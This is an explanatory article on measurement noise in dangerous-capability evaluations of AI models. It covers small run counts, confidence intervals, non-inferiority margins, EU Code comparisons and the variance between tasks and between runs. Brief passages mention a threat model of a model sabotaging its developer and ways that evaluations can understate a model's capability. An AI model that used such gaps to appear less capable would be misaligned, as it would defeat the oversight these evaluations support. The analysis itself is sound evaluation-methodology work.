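# Measurement noise in dangerous-capability evaluations: confidence intervals, small samples and when two models can be called comparable

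## Capability scores, repeated runs and confidence intervals

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands or outside human control. The standard examples are breaking into computer networks and helping to make a biological weapon. Companies test their own models, and governments and independent groups also run evaluations, often shortly before a release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper, proposed that developers check during and right after training which dangerous capabilities a model has and how controllable it is. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, wants to tie the results to thresholds. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* defines a capability threshold as an ability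 that signals a potentially severe risk, that evaluators can test for, and that should trigger particular precautions.

A score from such a test is an estimate, and the same model will usually get a somewhat different score if the evaluator repeats the test. The difference tends to be small with hundreds of short questions but can be very large with ten long attempts at one simulated attack. In that case, a claim that one model is stronger than another, or that the two are comparable, may reflect little more than luck. The statistical methods for handling this are old and mostly simple, though they need some care when there are so few runs.

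### What the tests look like

Cyber evaluations often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. A cyber range is a larger version, a simulated network that the model must attack in many stages. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI used a range named The Last Ones to test the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to takeover of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

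Biology tests more often consist of questions. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its danger threshold at a model that enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. The developer first measures the model's accuracy on public sets of biology questions, then runs a more in-depth test that compares its answers about weapons development with the ability of experts. AISI wrote its own questions and put more than 600 of them, on chemistry and biology, to five public models, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*.

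The network attack is an agentic evaluation, in which the model uses tools over many steps in an environment instead of answering one question. A scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop in which it acts. A task is one problem with its own success criterion, and a run (or attempt) is one complete try at a task from a fresh start. The pass rate is the share of runs that succeed. Evaluators use it to estimate the model's underlying success probability, which they can't observe directly because it is the share of runs that would succeed if they could repeat the run forever.

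### Why agentic samples are small

AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones and five runs on each of its harder capture-the-flag tasks. The number of tasks can be even smaller than the number of runs. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on two purpose-built ranges.

Part of the reason is that the tasks are long. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in step with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. Each attempt at The Last Ones could use up to 100 million. One run of that size by Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, cost about $80 and took around ten hours, according to figures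 from AISI's research paper cited by Bowley in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, so a run of the same length would cost about $400, and a hundred runs about $40,000.

A government or a large laboratory could afford that sum, but it covers only one model on one task at one limit, and an evaluator usually wants several of each. Costs multiply in the same way in cheaper fields. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that three repeats of every setting would mean 96 passes through its task sets, at a total cost of about $7,500. The study repeated all the baselines and some of the other settings, and left 15 settings with a single pass.

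AISI describes rigorous testing on tight timelines, particularly before deployment, as a key challenge, and it groups its tests by how long they take. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests with more manual work take one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming (specialists probing the model by hand) can take several weeks. Evaluators can run attempts in parallel to finish sooner, but this doesn't reduce the cost.

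### Ten runs at 30%

If a model has a 30% chance of succeeding at a task on each of ten independent runs, the probability of exactly k successes is C(10, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(10−k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed.

| Successes in 10 runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2.8% | 12.1% | 23.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% |

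Only about a quarter of such experiments produce three successes, the result that matches the true rate. About one evaluator in eight would see a single success and report a pass rate of 10%, and about one in 27 would see six and report 60%, even though the model is the same. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of its ten attempts, so its underlying probability of success could be well above or below 30%.

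The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would take with unlimited data of the same kind. For runs that either pass or fail, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success probability and n is the number of runs. Here that gives 14.5 percentage points. Because n is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. Forty runs would reduce it to 7.2 points, and a thousand would reduce it to 1.4.

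A 95% confidence interval is a range made by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The textbook procedure takes the estimate plus and minus 1.96 standard errors, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets it out for tests with many questions. For three successes in ten, it gives a range from about 2% to 58%. Because the 95% describes the procedure over many studies, it is not the probability that this particular range contains the true value.

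Ten runs are too few for the textbook procedure to reach 95%. If the true probability is 30%, the range contains it after two to six successes and misses it after any other result. The table's entries for those five results add up to 84%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also warns that intervals of this kind can understate uncertainty when the evaluation set is small.

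Many readers mistake a confidence interval for a credible interval, which is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given a statistical model and a prior. The prior describes how plausible each value was before the runs. It is open to dispute, and it affects the credible interval more when there are few runs.

Suppose many earlier runs have put an older model's success probability at 30%, and a new model succeeds in six runs out of ten. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference between the models. If the new model's success probability were also 30%, six or more successes would have a probability of 4.7%, just under the 5% that researchers customarily treat as the limit for a "statistically significant" result. If results at least as unlikely in the other direction also count, zero successes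 must be included and the p-value rises to 7.6%. A conclusion that depends on this choice is weak. The 4.7% is also not the probability that the two models are equally capable, because the calculation assumes that they are.

Power is the probability that a planned test detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Suppose the new model's true success probability is 60%, twice the old model's, and the evaluator runs the new model ten times and reports a difference only if it succeeds six or more times. The test's power is then 63%, so the evaluator would find no significant difference in the other 37% of such studies.

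### Error that more runs do not remove

All of this concerns random error, which raises some results, lowers others, and averages out as data accumulate. Systematic error shifts every run in the same direction, so more runs don't reduce it.

The token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write before the evaluator stops the run, is an example. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If an evaluator had stopped every run at 10 million, all of them would have failed, however many there were. With a procedure suited to small counts, the confidence interval would have narrowed toward 0% as runs were added, even for a model that sometimes finishes the attack with a larger budget. The 0% would correctly measure what the model does with 10 million tokens, but it would understate what an attacker could get out of the model, and the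 narrow interval would make the figure look reliable.

Systematic error can also inflate a model's score. AISI points out that evaluators overestimate capability if they tune prompts and scaffolds on the tasks they later use for scoring, so it keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing.

### What a confidence interval does not mean

A confidence interval gives a range for the average score, not for single runs. In the ten-run example, the interval is 2% to 58%, but every run scores either 0% or 100%, so none falls inside it.

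The confusion is more likely when each score is itself an average over many tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4%, and its ten scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. Their standard deviation, the typical distance of one score from the average, was 1.0 points. The standard error of the average is smaller by a factor of √10, so about 0.3 points. A chart can show either number as a bar or a shaded band. The band in AISI's chart of progress on The Last Ones instead runs from the worst run to the best at each token budget. A conference checklist reprinted in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) asks authors to state whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and which sources of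 variation it captures.

That last request matters because an interval reflects only the variation in the data used to compute it. The 0.3 points come from repeating the same 500 problems, so they measure how precisely ten passes fix the agent's average on those problems, not how it would do on 500 others. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool, so the choice of problems adds uncertainty. For this agent, his approach gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, some six times larger. An interval from ten attempts at The Last Ones has a more serious limit. It covers only chance variation between attempts on one simulated network, and the sample has no second network to show how much the choice of network matters.

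### Error bars in language-model evaluation

As late as 2024, most evaluators did not report any of this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced language-model benchmarks, and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) found that the developers of 14 out of 24 AI benchmarks had neither evaluated the same model more than once nor reported significance or uncertainty. Miller, who works at Anthropic, wrote in November 2024 that error bars were "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer tests. He named the Llama 3 report as an exception, but thought its intervals were too narrow in some cases and too wide in others. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) explained his recommendations in plainer language,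 and in 2025 AISI published a statistical framework for checking automated graders.

Agentic testing has been slower to change. Bjarnason and colleagues describe one run per task as still standard practice in research papers, model releases and public leaderboards. Many published improvements are 2 or 3 percentage points, but in the team's 60,000 runs, the same configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single pass through the benchmark they picked.

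## Deciding what the comparison has to show

Suppose an evaluator gives an older model, B, and a new model, A, ten attempts each at the same simulated attack. B succeeds three times and A four times. A report could call A more capable than B, comparable to B, no more capable than B, or still below some danger threshold. These are four different claims, and the result supports none of them. Two identical models would often differ by one success. If A's true success probability were 60%, twice B's observed rate, A would still get four or fewer successes in about one study out of six. The result doesn't even rule out that A has reached a threshold as high as 50%, because a model with exactly that success probability gets four or fewer successes 38% of the time.

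### Four claims

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the evaluator keeps unless the data clearly contradict it. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to reject it. With too few runs, the evaluator will usually fail to reject the null hypothesis even if it is false.

In the table, pA and pB are the two models' success probabilities and p₀ is a danger threshold. The margin, δ, is the largest difference between the models that would not change the decision.

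| Claim | Null hypothesis | Who carries the burden of proof | Error that is costly for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is more capable than B | pA ≤ pB | Whoever says that capability has risen | Missing a real increase |
| A and B are comparable | They differ by δ or more, in either direction | Whoever says that the models are alike | Calling them alike when A is ahead by δ or more |
| A is no more capable than B | pA exceeds pB by δ or more | Whoever wants to treat A like B | Accepting A when it is ahead by δ or more |
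| A is below the danger threshold | pA ≥ p₀ | Whoever says that A is too weak to be dangerous | Accepting A when it is at or above p₀ |

A small study makes the first claim hard to establish, which suits a developer who would rather not find an increase. Having few runs also makes the other three claims hard to establish, but the developer is usually the one who needs to establish those. Evaluators reverse the burden of proof when they look for a difference, fail to find one and report that the models are comparable. By that reasoning, someone who ran each model once could call any two models comparable, because one run of each could never show a significant difference.

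The third claim is often the one needed for a safety decision, since it rarely matters if the new model is weaker. Statisticians call it a non-inferiority claim. The term comes from drug trials that aim to show a new drug is not much worse than the old one, though here "worse" means more dangerous.

The fourth claim concerns a single model. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi frame it as a one-sided test of whether the model's success rate is below a fixed threshold. They applied the test to published data and concluded that several widely cited findings of no dangerous capability came from evaluations too small to support them at the thresholds their policy claims implied. For instance, ten failures in ten runs would not show that a model's success rate is below 10%, because a model with a rate of exactly 10% would fail all ten runs 35% of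 the time.

The third claim can also be true when the fourth is false, and vice versa. A can be no more capable than B and still be dangerous, if B is already above the danger threshold. If B is far below the threshold, even a much more capable A can still be under it.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

Several exemptions in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) depend on a claim of the third kind. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's page about the Code, its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

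Under Appendix 2 of the chapter, a company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter appeared, or have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees such models. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

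- The company foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", on any of the relevant light-weight benchmarks.
- The company knows of no differences in design, capabilities or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

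Companies may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk. In the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the second condition specifies benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities, but the version in the Commission's July 2025 PDF does not.

The difficult phrase is "margin of error", which usually means half the width of a confidence interval. If a company could ignore any difference smaller than that, a noisier test would make it easier to qualify. If one model succeeded in three of ten runs and the other in seven, the textbook 95% interval for the difference would extend just over 40 percentage points either side, so even those two results would count as equal. The word "negligible" is evidence against this reading. A later sentence in the appendix also requires companies to allow for measurement errors with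 a "sufficiently wide safety margin", so more uncertainty should make it harder to qualify.

The most sensible reading is a non-inferiority claim with a small δ, but the European Commission specifies neither δ nor a minimum number of runs. The chapter's glossary, though, lists large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power among ways to show that an evaluation is sound.

Some tolerance is necessary because the condition covers all the benchmarks at once. If a company compared two equally capable models on five independent benchmarks and ties were rare, the new model would score higher on at least one of them about 97% of the time. A strict comparison of raw scores would therefore reject almost every harmless model that was only as capable as the old one.

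A lightweight benchmark with hundreds of short questions has little random error, but its score may be weak evidence of whether a model can complete a 32-step network attack. The other two conditions partly make up for this, but they depend on what the company knows or can foresee.

A wrong decision here is hard to correct because the resulting exemptions remove much of the outside testing that could expose the mistake. The company needn't have independent external evaluators test the model for that risk before release, or give such evaluators free access for that purpose afterwards. It also needn't publish a summary of its report on the model, though the report itself still has to justify the comparison. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office.

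The European Commission's Code contains a second comparison, with a different reference. A model is exempt from the chapter's security commitment, which covers protection against theft, if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This is the first claim in the table, with the new model as B, and the serious error is to find inferiority where there is none. The clause sets no margin, and "at least one" lets a company choose the downloadable model with the best score. Suppose five downloadable models each have a true success probability of 30%, and an evaluator runs each ten times. The best of the five will score 50% or more in 56% of such studies, so a company that compares its own model with that score would be using a reference partly inflated by luck.

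### Comparisons in company policies

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn the Code into a company policy. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the draft from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer. The draft adopts the "similarly safe or safer" conditions almost unchanged, but for chemical and biological weapons it treats similarity to certain models as a reason to presume danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each decided, as a precaution, that one of their models (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, respectively) might have reached the company's own danger threshold in biology. In METR's draft, the developer presumes that a model with similar scores to these on biological proxy tests has also reached the danger tier, unless later evidence indicates otherwise.

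Similarity to the reference models is the alarming result here, so missing it is the more serious error. A strict test of comparability would make that error more likely, because a developer with few runs could rarely prove similarity and could then carry on as though the model were safe. The model should instead be presumed comparable unless the developer shows that it is weaker than the reference models by a meaningful amount.

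When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it used the first kind of claim as a trigger, promising a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). The promise responded to a difficulty with the fourth kind of claim. Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a sabotage report for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

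That response was cautious, but the word "clearly" puts the burden of proof on whoever says that capability has risen, so a small or noisy evaluation could leave a stronger model without a report. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy two weeks later, and version 3.0 introduced reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models. These reports depend less on whether one model clearly exceeds another. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the added transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting by Anthropic, which has an interest in the results.

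OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability is an example of the fourth claim. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains the threshold. By then, OpenAI had said that its Astra model might reach the Critical level. After more evaluations, it concluded that Astra did, and announced this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

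In practice, the burden of proof depends on what happens while the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it advances to the next stage of development or release. With the same data and threshold, uncertainty counts against release if reviewers hold a model back until the evidence is sufficient, but in favour of release if they stop only models shown to be dangerous.

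### One success or a success rate

The four claims are about success probabilities, but evaluators have to decide whether they need a probability. According to OpenAI, the Critical designation means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, "can" discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every move. OpenAI is claiming that the capability exists, without stating a success rate. METR's draft instead sets its cyber tier at 50% reliability on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

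One genuine success proves that a model has a capability under the conditions of the test. The first time Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, it showed that it could complete that attack with that scaffold and token budget. The other nine attempts helped to estimate how often it would succeed. An evaluator should still read the record of a lone success carefully, because a leaked solution or a faulty grader can produce a false one. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question is much weaker evidence, since a model can guess.

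Whether each model has ever succeeded at a task is a poor basis for comparing the two. If A succeeds once in ten runs and B never does, the evaluator knows that A can do the task but doesn't know whether B can. Even if both models have a 10% chance of success on each run, one will succeed at least once and the other never in about 45% of comparisons with ten runs per model.

Even a numerical threshold can leave unclear what should be measured. An earlier version of Anthropic's threshold for AI research referred to compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic explained in April 2026 that version 3.1 of the policy specified the first meaning. The two could differ greatly, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power.

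### Attackers who can retry

A success rate describes one attempt, but an attacker may make many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success probability per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | nearly 100% |
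| 60% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Whether two models look comparable depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. Models that succeed 30% and 60% of the time are far apart on a single attempt, but an attacker with ten attempts will almost always succeed with either. Models that succeed 1% and 10% of the time look close on a single attempt but are about 56 percentage points apart after ten. For an attacker with plenty of attempts, the differences that matter most are among low success rates, where a small sample will often contain no successes.

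Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions pass@5 results in evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Comparing one model's pass@5 score with another's single-attempt score would be a mistake, since a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a pass@5 of 41%.

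The formula holds only if attempts are independent, and real ones often aren't. Suppose a model's attempts succeed 20% of the time on half of all networks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 10%, but ten attempts at one randomly chosen network have only a 45% chance of at least one success, compared with the 65% the formula gives. The chance is 65% if the attacker picks a new network at random for each attempt. Failed attempts can also alert a defender, which makes later ones less likely to succeed, or teach the attacker something, which makes them more likely to succeed.

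Retries also help only if the attacker can recognise a success and tolerate the failures. Trying a stolen password takes little effort and shows whether it works. Someone with ten different protocols for making a pathogen may need weeks of laboratory work to find out whether any of them is right, so the single-attempt success rate is more relevant in that case.

For some threats the attacker needs to succeed every time. METR notes in its draft that strategic sabotage by a model inside an AI company probably requires high reliability on long projects. If one failure would expose the model, the comparison should use the probability of k successes in a row, p^k, where p is the success rate per step. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes ten in a row 35% of the time, while one that succeeds at 99% does so 90% of the time. The same 9-point difference would hardly matter to an attacker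 with ten retries.

### Setting the margin before the data

The evaluator should base the margin on the decision that the comparison will inform. The evaluator first identifies what would change if A were more capable than B, such as the safeguards, the list of permitted users or the release date, then finds the smallest increase in capability that would justify that change and expresses it in terms of the quantity that the evaluation measures.

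In an invented example, B succeeds in 10% of attempts. The company thinks that B's safeguards would be adequate for A as long as an attacker using A had less than a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. With B, that chance is already 65%. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.75 gives p = 12.9%, so the margin is 2.9 percentage points above B's success rate on a single attempt. Statistics can convert the 75% limit into a margin, but the limit itself is a judgement about harm that people who understand the threat and the safeguards have to make.

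To test a margin this narrow, an evaluator would need well over a thousand runs of each model, by the usual approximation, for an 80% chance of showing that two equally capable models are within the margin. Choosing a margin to fit a budget of ten runs would mean setting it at roughly 30 points. A model with a 40% success rate would then count as no more capable than B, even though it would give the attacker a 99% chance of success. If the budget can't cover the runs that the right margin requires, the evaluator can look for tasks that cost less to run and predict the result, or the company can apply the stricter safeguards without waiting for proof.

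Anthropic had a related problem with its first scaling policy, which included a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin for further increases in a model's scale. In October 2024, the company acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

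The margin δ is a tolerance, so a larger δ makes it easier for A to pass, whereas a larger safety margin, in the sense used in the European Commission's Code, makes it harder. That safety margin allows for what the evaluation may have missed. The Code's examples include capability gains after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that attackers get around. If δ is 5 points and the evaluator allows 2 points for these possibilities, the data should show that A is ahead by less than 3 points.

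Every release also needs to be compared with the same original model, because small permitted increases can add up. If each new model may exceed its predecessor by a little under 2.9 points and then become the reference for the next, five releases could raise the success rate from 10% to more than 24%, and an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts from 65% to about 94%. The Code doesn't clearly prevent this, since a model that qualified by comparison can apparently serve as a reference later if it meets the other conditions.

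All of these choices lose much of their value if the evaluator makes them after seeing the results. Suppose many earlier runs have put B's success probability at 30%, A's true probability is 60%, and the evaluator runs A ten times. Under a crude rule, the evaluator accepts A as no more capable than B if A's observed rate is at most 10 points above B's, which means four successes or fewer. This wrongly accepts A 17% of the time. An evaluator who would widen the margin to 20 points after seeing five successes wrongly accepts A 37% of the time, and one who would also widen it to 30 points after seeing six does so 62% of the time.

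An evaluator who chooses the margin after seeing the results can bias the comparison without being dishonest. Margins of 10 and 20 points can both be reasonably defended, and the case for 20 can easily seem more persuasive once a margin of 10 has led to an unwelcome conclusion. Choosing the quantity afterwards creates the same problem. If two models succeed on 30% and 60% of single attempts, they differ by 30 points, but their chances of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts differ by less than 3 points. The evaluator could therefore report either a large difference or almost none. A dated plan guards against this if it names the claim, the reference model, the quantity and the margin, and if someone outside the company receives it before the first run.

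## Sources of random variation, and how many tasks and runs are needed

After fixing the claim and the margin, an evaluator still has to decide how many tasks to use and how many times to run each one. Four hundred runs can leave more than twice as much uncertainty in an average score when they cover 40 tasks as when they cover 400, because repeating a task reduces the random variation between runs but not the variation from the choice of tasks.

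### Task variance and run variance

Task-to-task variation occurs because a model is more likely to succeed on some tasks than on others. Run-to-run variation occurs because the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on another. The usual measure of each is its variance (the squared standard deviation), because the variances of independent sources add up.

The task variance is the variance of the model's success probability across tasks. The run variance is the variance of a single run's score on a given task, averaged over the tasks. On a pass/fail task with success probability p, it is p(1 − p). This is zero if the model always or never succeeds, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the model succeeds half the time. With n tasks and k independent runs of each:

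variance of the average score = task variance/n + run variance/(n × k)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Suppose there are 40 tasks, the task variance is 0.10 and the run variance is 0.12, which would fit a model that passes about a third of its runs. With one run per task, the variance is 0.10/40 + 0.12/40 = 0.0055, so the standard error is 7.4 percentage points. With ten runs per task, the second term falls to a tenth and the standard error is 5.3 points. More runs on the same 40 tasks can't bring it below 5.0 points, the square root of 0.10/40.

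| Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error, claim about tasks of this kind | Standard error, claim about these 40 tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 7.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 2 | 80 | 6.3 points | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 200 | 5.6 points | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 400 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 4,000 | 5.0 points | 0.5 points |

Task variance matters when the claim is about this kind of task in general. An evaluator who reports that a model can attack corporate networks means networks beyond the 40 in the test, and another 40 would have given a different average. If the claim is only about these 40 tasks, the first term, task variance, drops out because no other tasks could have been sampled. A developer might want that narrower figure to check whether a software update changed the score on an unchanged test. Claims about danger are usually broader, because real attackers will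 target networks other than the evaluator's simulated ones.

With so few tasks, the wider claim is very uncertain. If the task variance is 0.10, the standard error with two tasks is at least 22 points, however many runs there are. The formula also assumes, as Miller does, that the tasks are a random sample. Evaluators usually choose or build tasks deliberately, and the standard error doesn't measure any resulting bias towards easy or hard ones.

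A common mistake is to pool all the runs and treat them as independent. In the example with ten runs per task, this would give a standard error of 2.3 points, less than half the correct figure for the wider claim. Miller warns against this because several answers to the same question are not independent draws.

Pooling all runs can make the standard error too large or too small, depending on the claim. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested a small coding agent four times on each of 128 tasks, and it solved about 20% of the 512 runs. The pooled formula gives a standard error of 1.75 points. For a claim about these 128 tasks, the variation within tasks gives only 1.01 points, because the agent nearly always got the same result on most of them. For a claim about similar tasks, the published figures imply about 3.0 points.

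Estimating the task variance and the run variance separately takes at least two runs per task. With k runs per task, the evaluator multiplies each task's observed pass rate by its observed failure rate and then by k/(k − 1), which corrects for the small number of runs. The average of these values over tasks is the estimated run variance. The variance of the observed pass rates overstates the task variance because it also includes random variation from the runs, so the evaluator subtracts the run variance divided by k. With one run per task, the spread of the scores still gives a valid standard error for the wider claim, but the evaluator can't tell how much additional runs would reduce it.

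### Why identical runs differ

A language model draws each token at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and at temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely one. In practice, rounding errors and the way a server batches requests still change some tokens, and in an agentic task the model then continues from different text.

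Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero in which the model Qwen3-32B tried to fix the same software problem. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, then differed slightly in wording. In one, the model searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the problem. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text.

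Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier. Their standard deviation between passes through the benchmark was 1.0 to 1.8 points, compared with 0.7 to 1.5 at the temperatures the models' developers recommend. It also changed what the test measured, because one agent's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, and gives an example. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the run variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The run variance disappears, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4. A single pass is therefore as noisy as before, and averaging repeated passes no longer reduces the noise.

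Some variation comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists tool errors, unstable web services, time limits and inconsistent graders. In its tests, any run longer than 120 seconds counted as a failure, so a slow connection could fail a run that would otherwise have passed.

### How large the variation is

Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, with ten passes each. The gap between a combination's best and worst passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. This gap tends to widen with more passes, so the standard deviation is more useful for planning. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, two passes of the same combination would differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time.

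Only tasks that a model sometimes solves contribute to run-to-run variation, so sorting tasks by whether the model succeeds always, sometimes or never shows where the variation comes from. *ORAgentBench* (2026) includes three runs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 107 problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. *cua-speedrun* (2026) includes five runs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a test of computer use.

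| Source and model | Tasks | Runs per task | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview with one scaffold | 500 | 5 (average over choices from 10) | 16% | 37% | 47% |
| *ORAgentBench*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 107 | 3 | 13% | 31% | 56% |
| *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, small coding agent | 128 | 8 | 8% | 27% | 65% |
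| *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 5 | 84% | 4% | 12% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a task is more likely to show mixed results over eight runs than over three. Even so, Astra's results hardly varied, so an evaluator would learn little by repeating those 50 tasks. DeepSWE-preview's results, by contrast, were mixed on more than a third of the problems.

Two runs can also solve a similar number of tasks without solving the same ones. *ReFold* (2026) reports seven configurations of an agent, each run twice on the same 50 tasks. In six configurations, the number solved changed by 1 to 3 between runs, but 2 to 7 tasks went from solved to unsolved and a similar number went the other way. In the seventh, the number solved rose from 17 to 25.

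Mustahsan and colleagues directly measured how much of the variance comes from tasks and how much from runs. They ran models 64 times on each of the 165 questions in GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use with three levels of difficulty, and on each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. They used the intraclass correlation, which is the task variance divided by the sum of the task and run variances. A value of 0.7 means that run-to-run variation makes up 30% of the variance of single runs.

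| GAIA level (questions) | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: intraclass correlation | GPT-5: accuracy | GPT-5: intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| 2 (86) | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| 3 (26) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |

On FRAMES, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight models and search settings. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation also improves. This goes too far, because the measure is a ratio that also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. At GAIA's hardest level, GPT-5 had a higher intraclass correlation than GPT-4o, even though the published figures imply that its run variance was also higher, at about 0.09 compared with 0.04. GPT-4o's correlation was low mainly because it failed nearly every question, which left little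 variation between questions. To judge whether a difference is real, an evaluator needs both the variance between questions and the variance between runs.

The same study shows why the corrections matter. GPT-4o's intraclass correlation at the hardest level was 0.43 with two runs per question and fell steadily to 0.30 with 64. The printed formula for the task variance doesn't subtract the part due to luck, and this omission would produce such a fall. An evaluator who relied on two runs would underestimate run-to-run variation. The paper also prints the pooled formula for the standard error, which would give an interval of about 21% to 24% for GPT-4o at GAIA's easiest level. The interval in the results table is 14.0% to 31.4%, which is close to the one calculated from the question averages.

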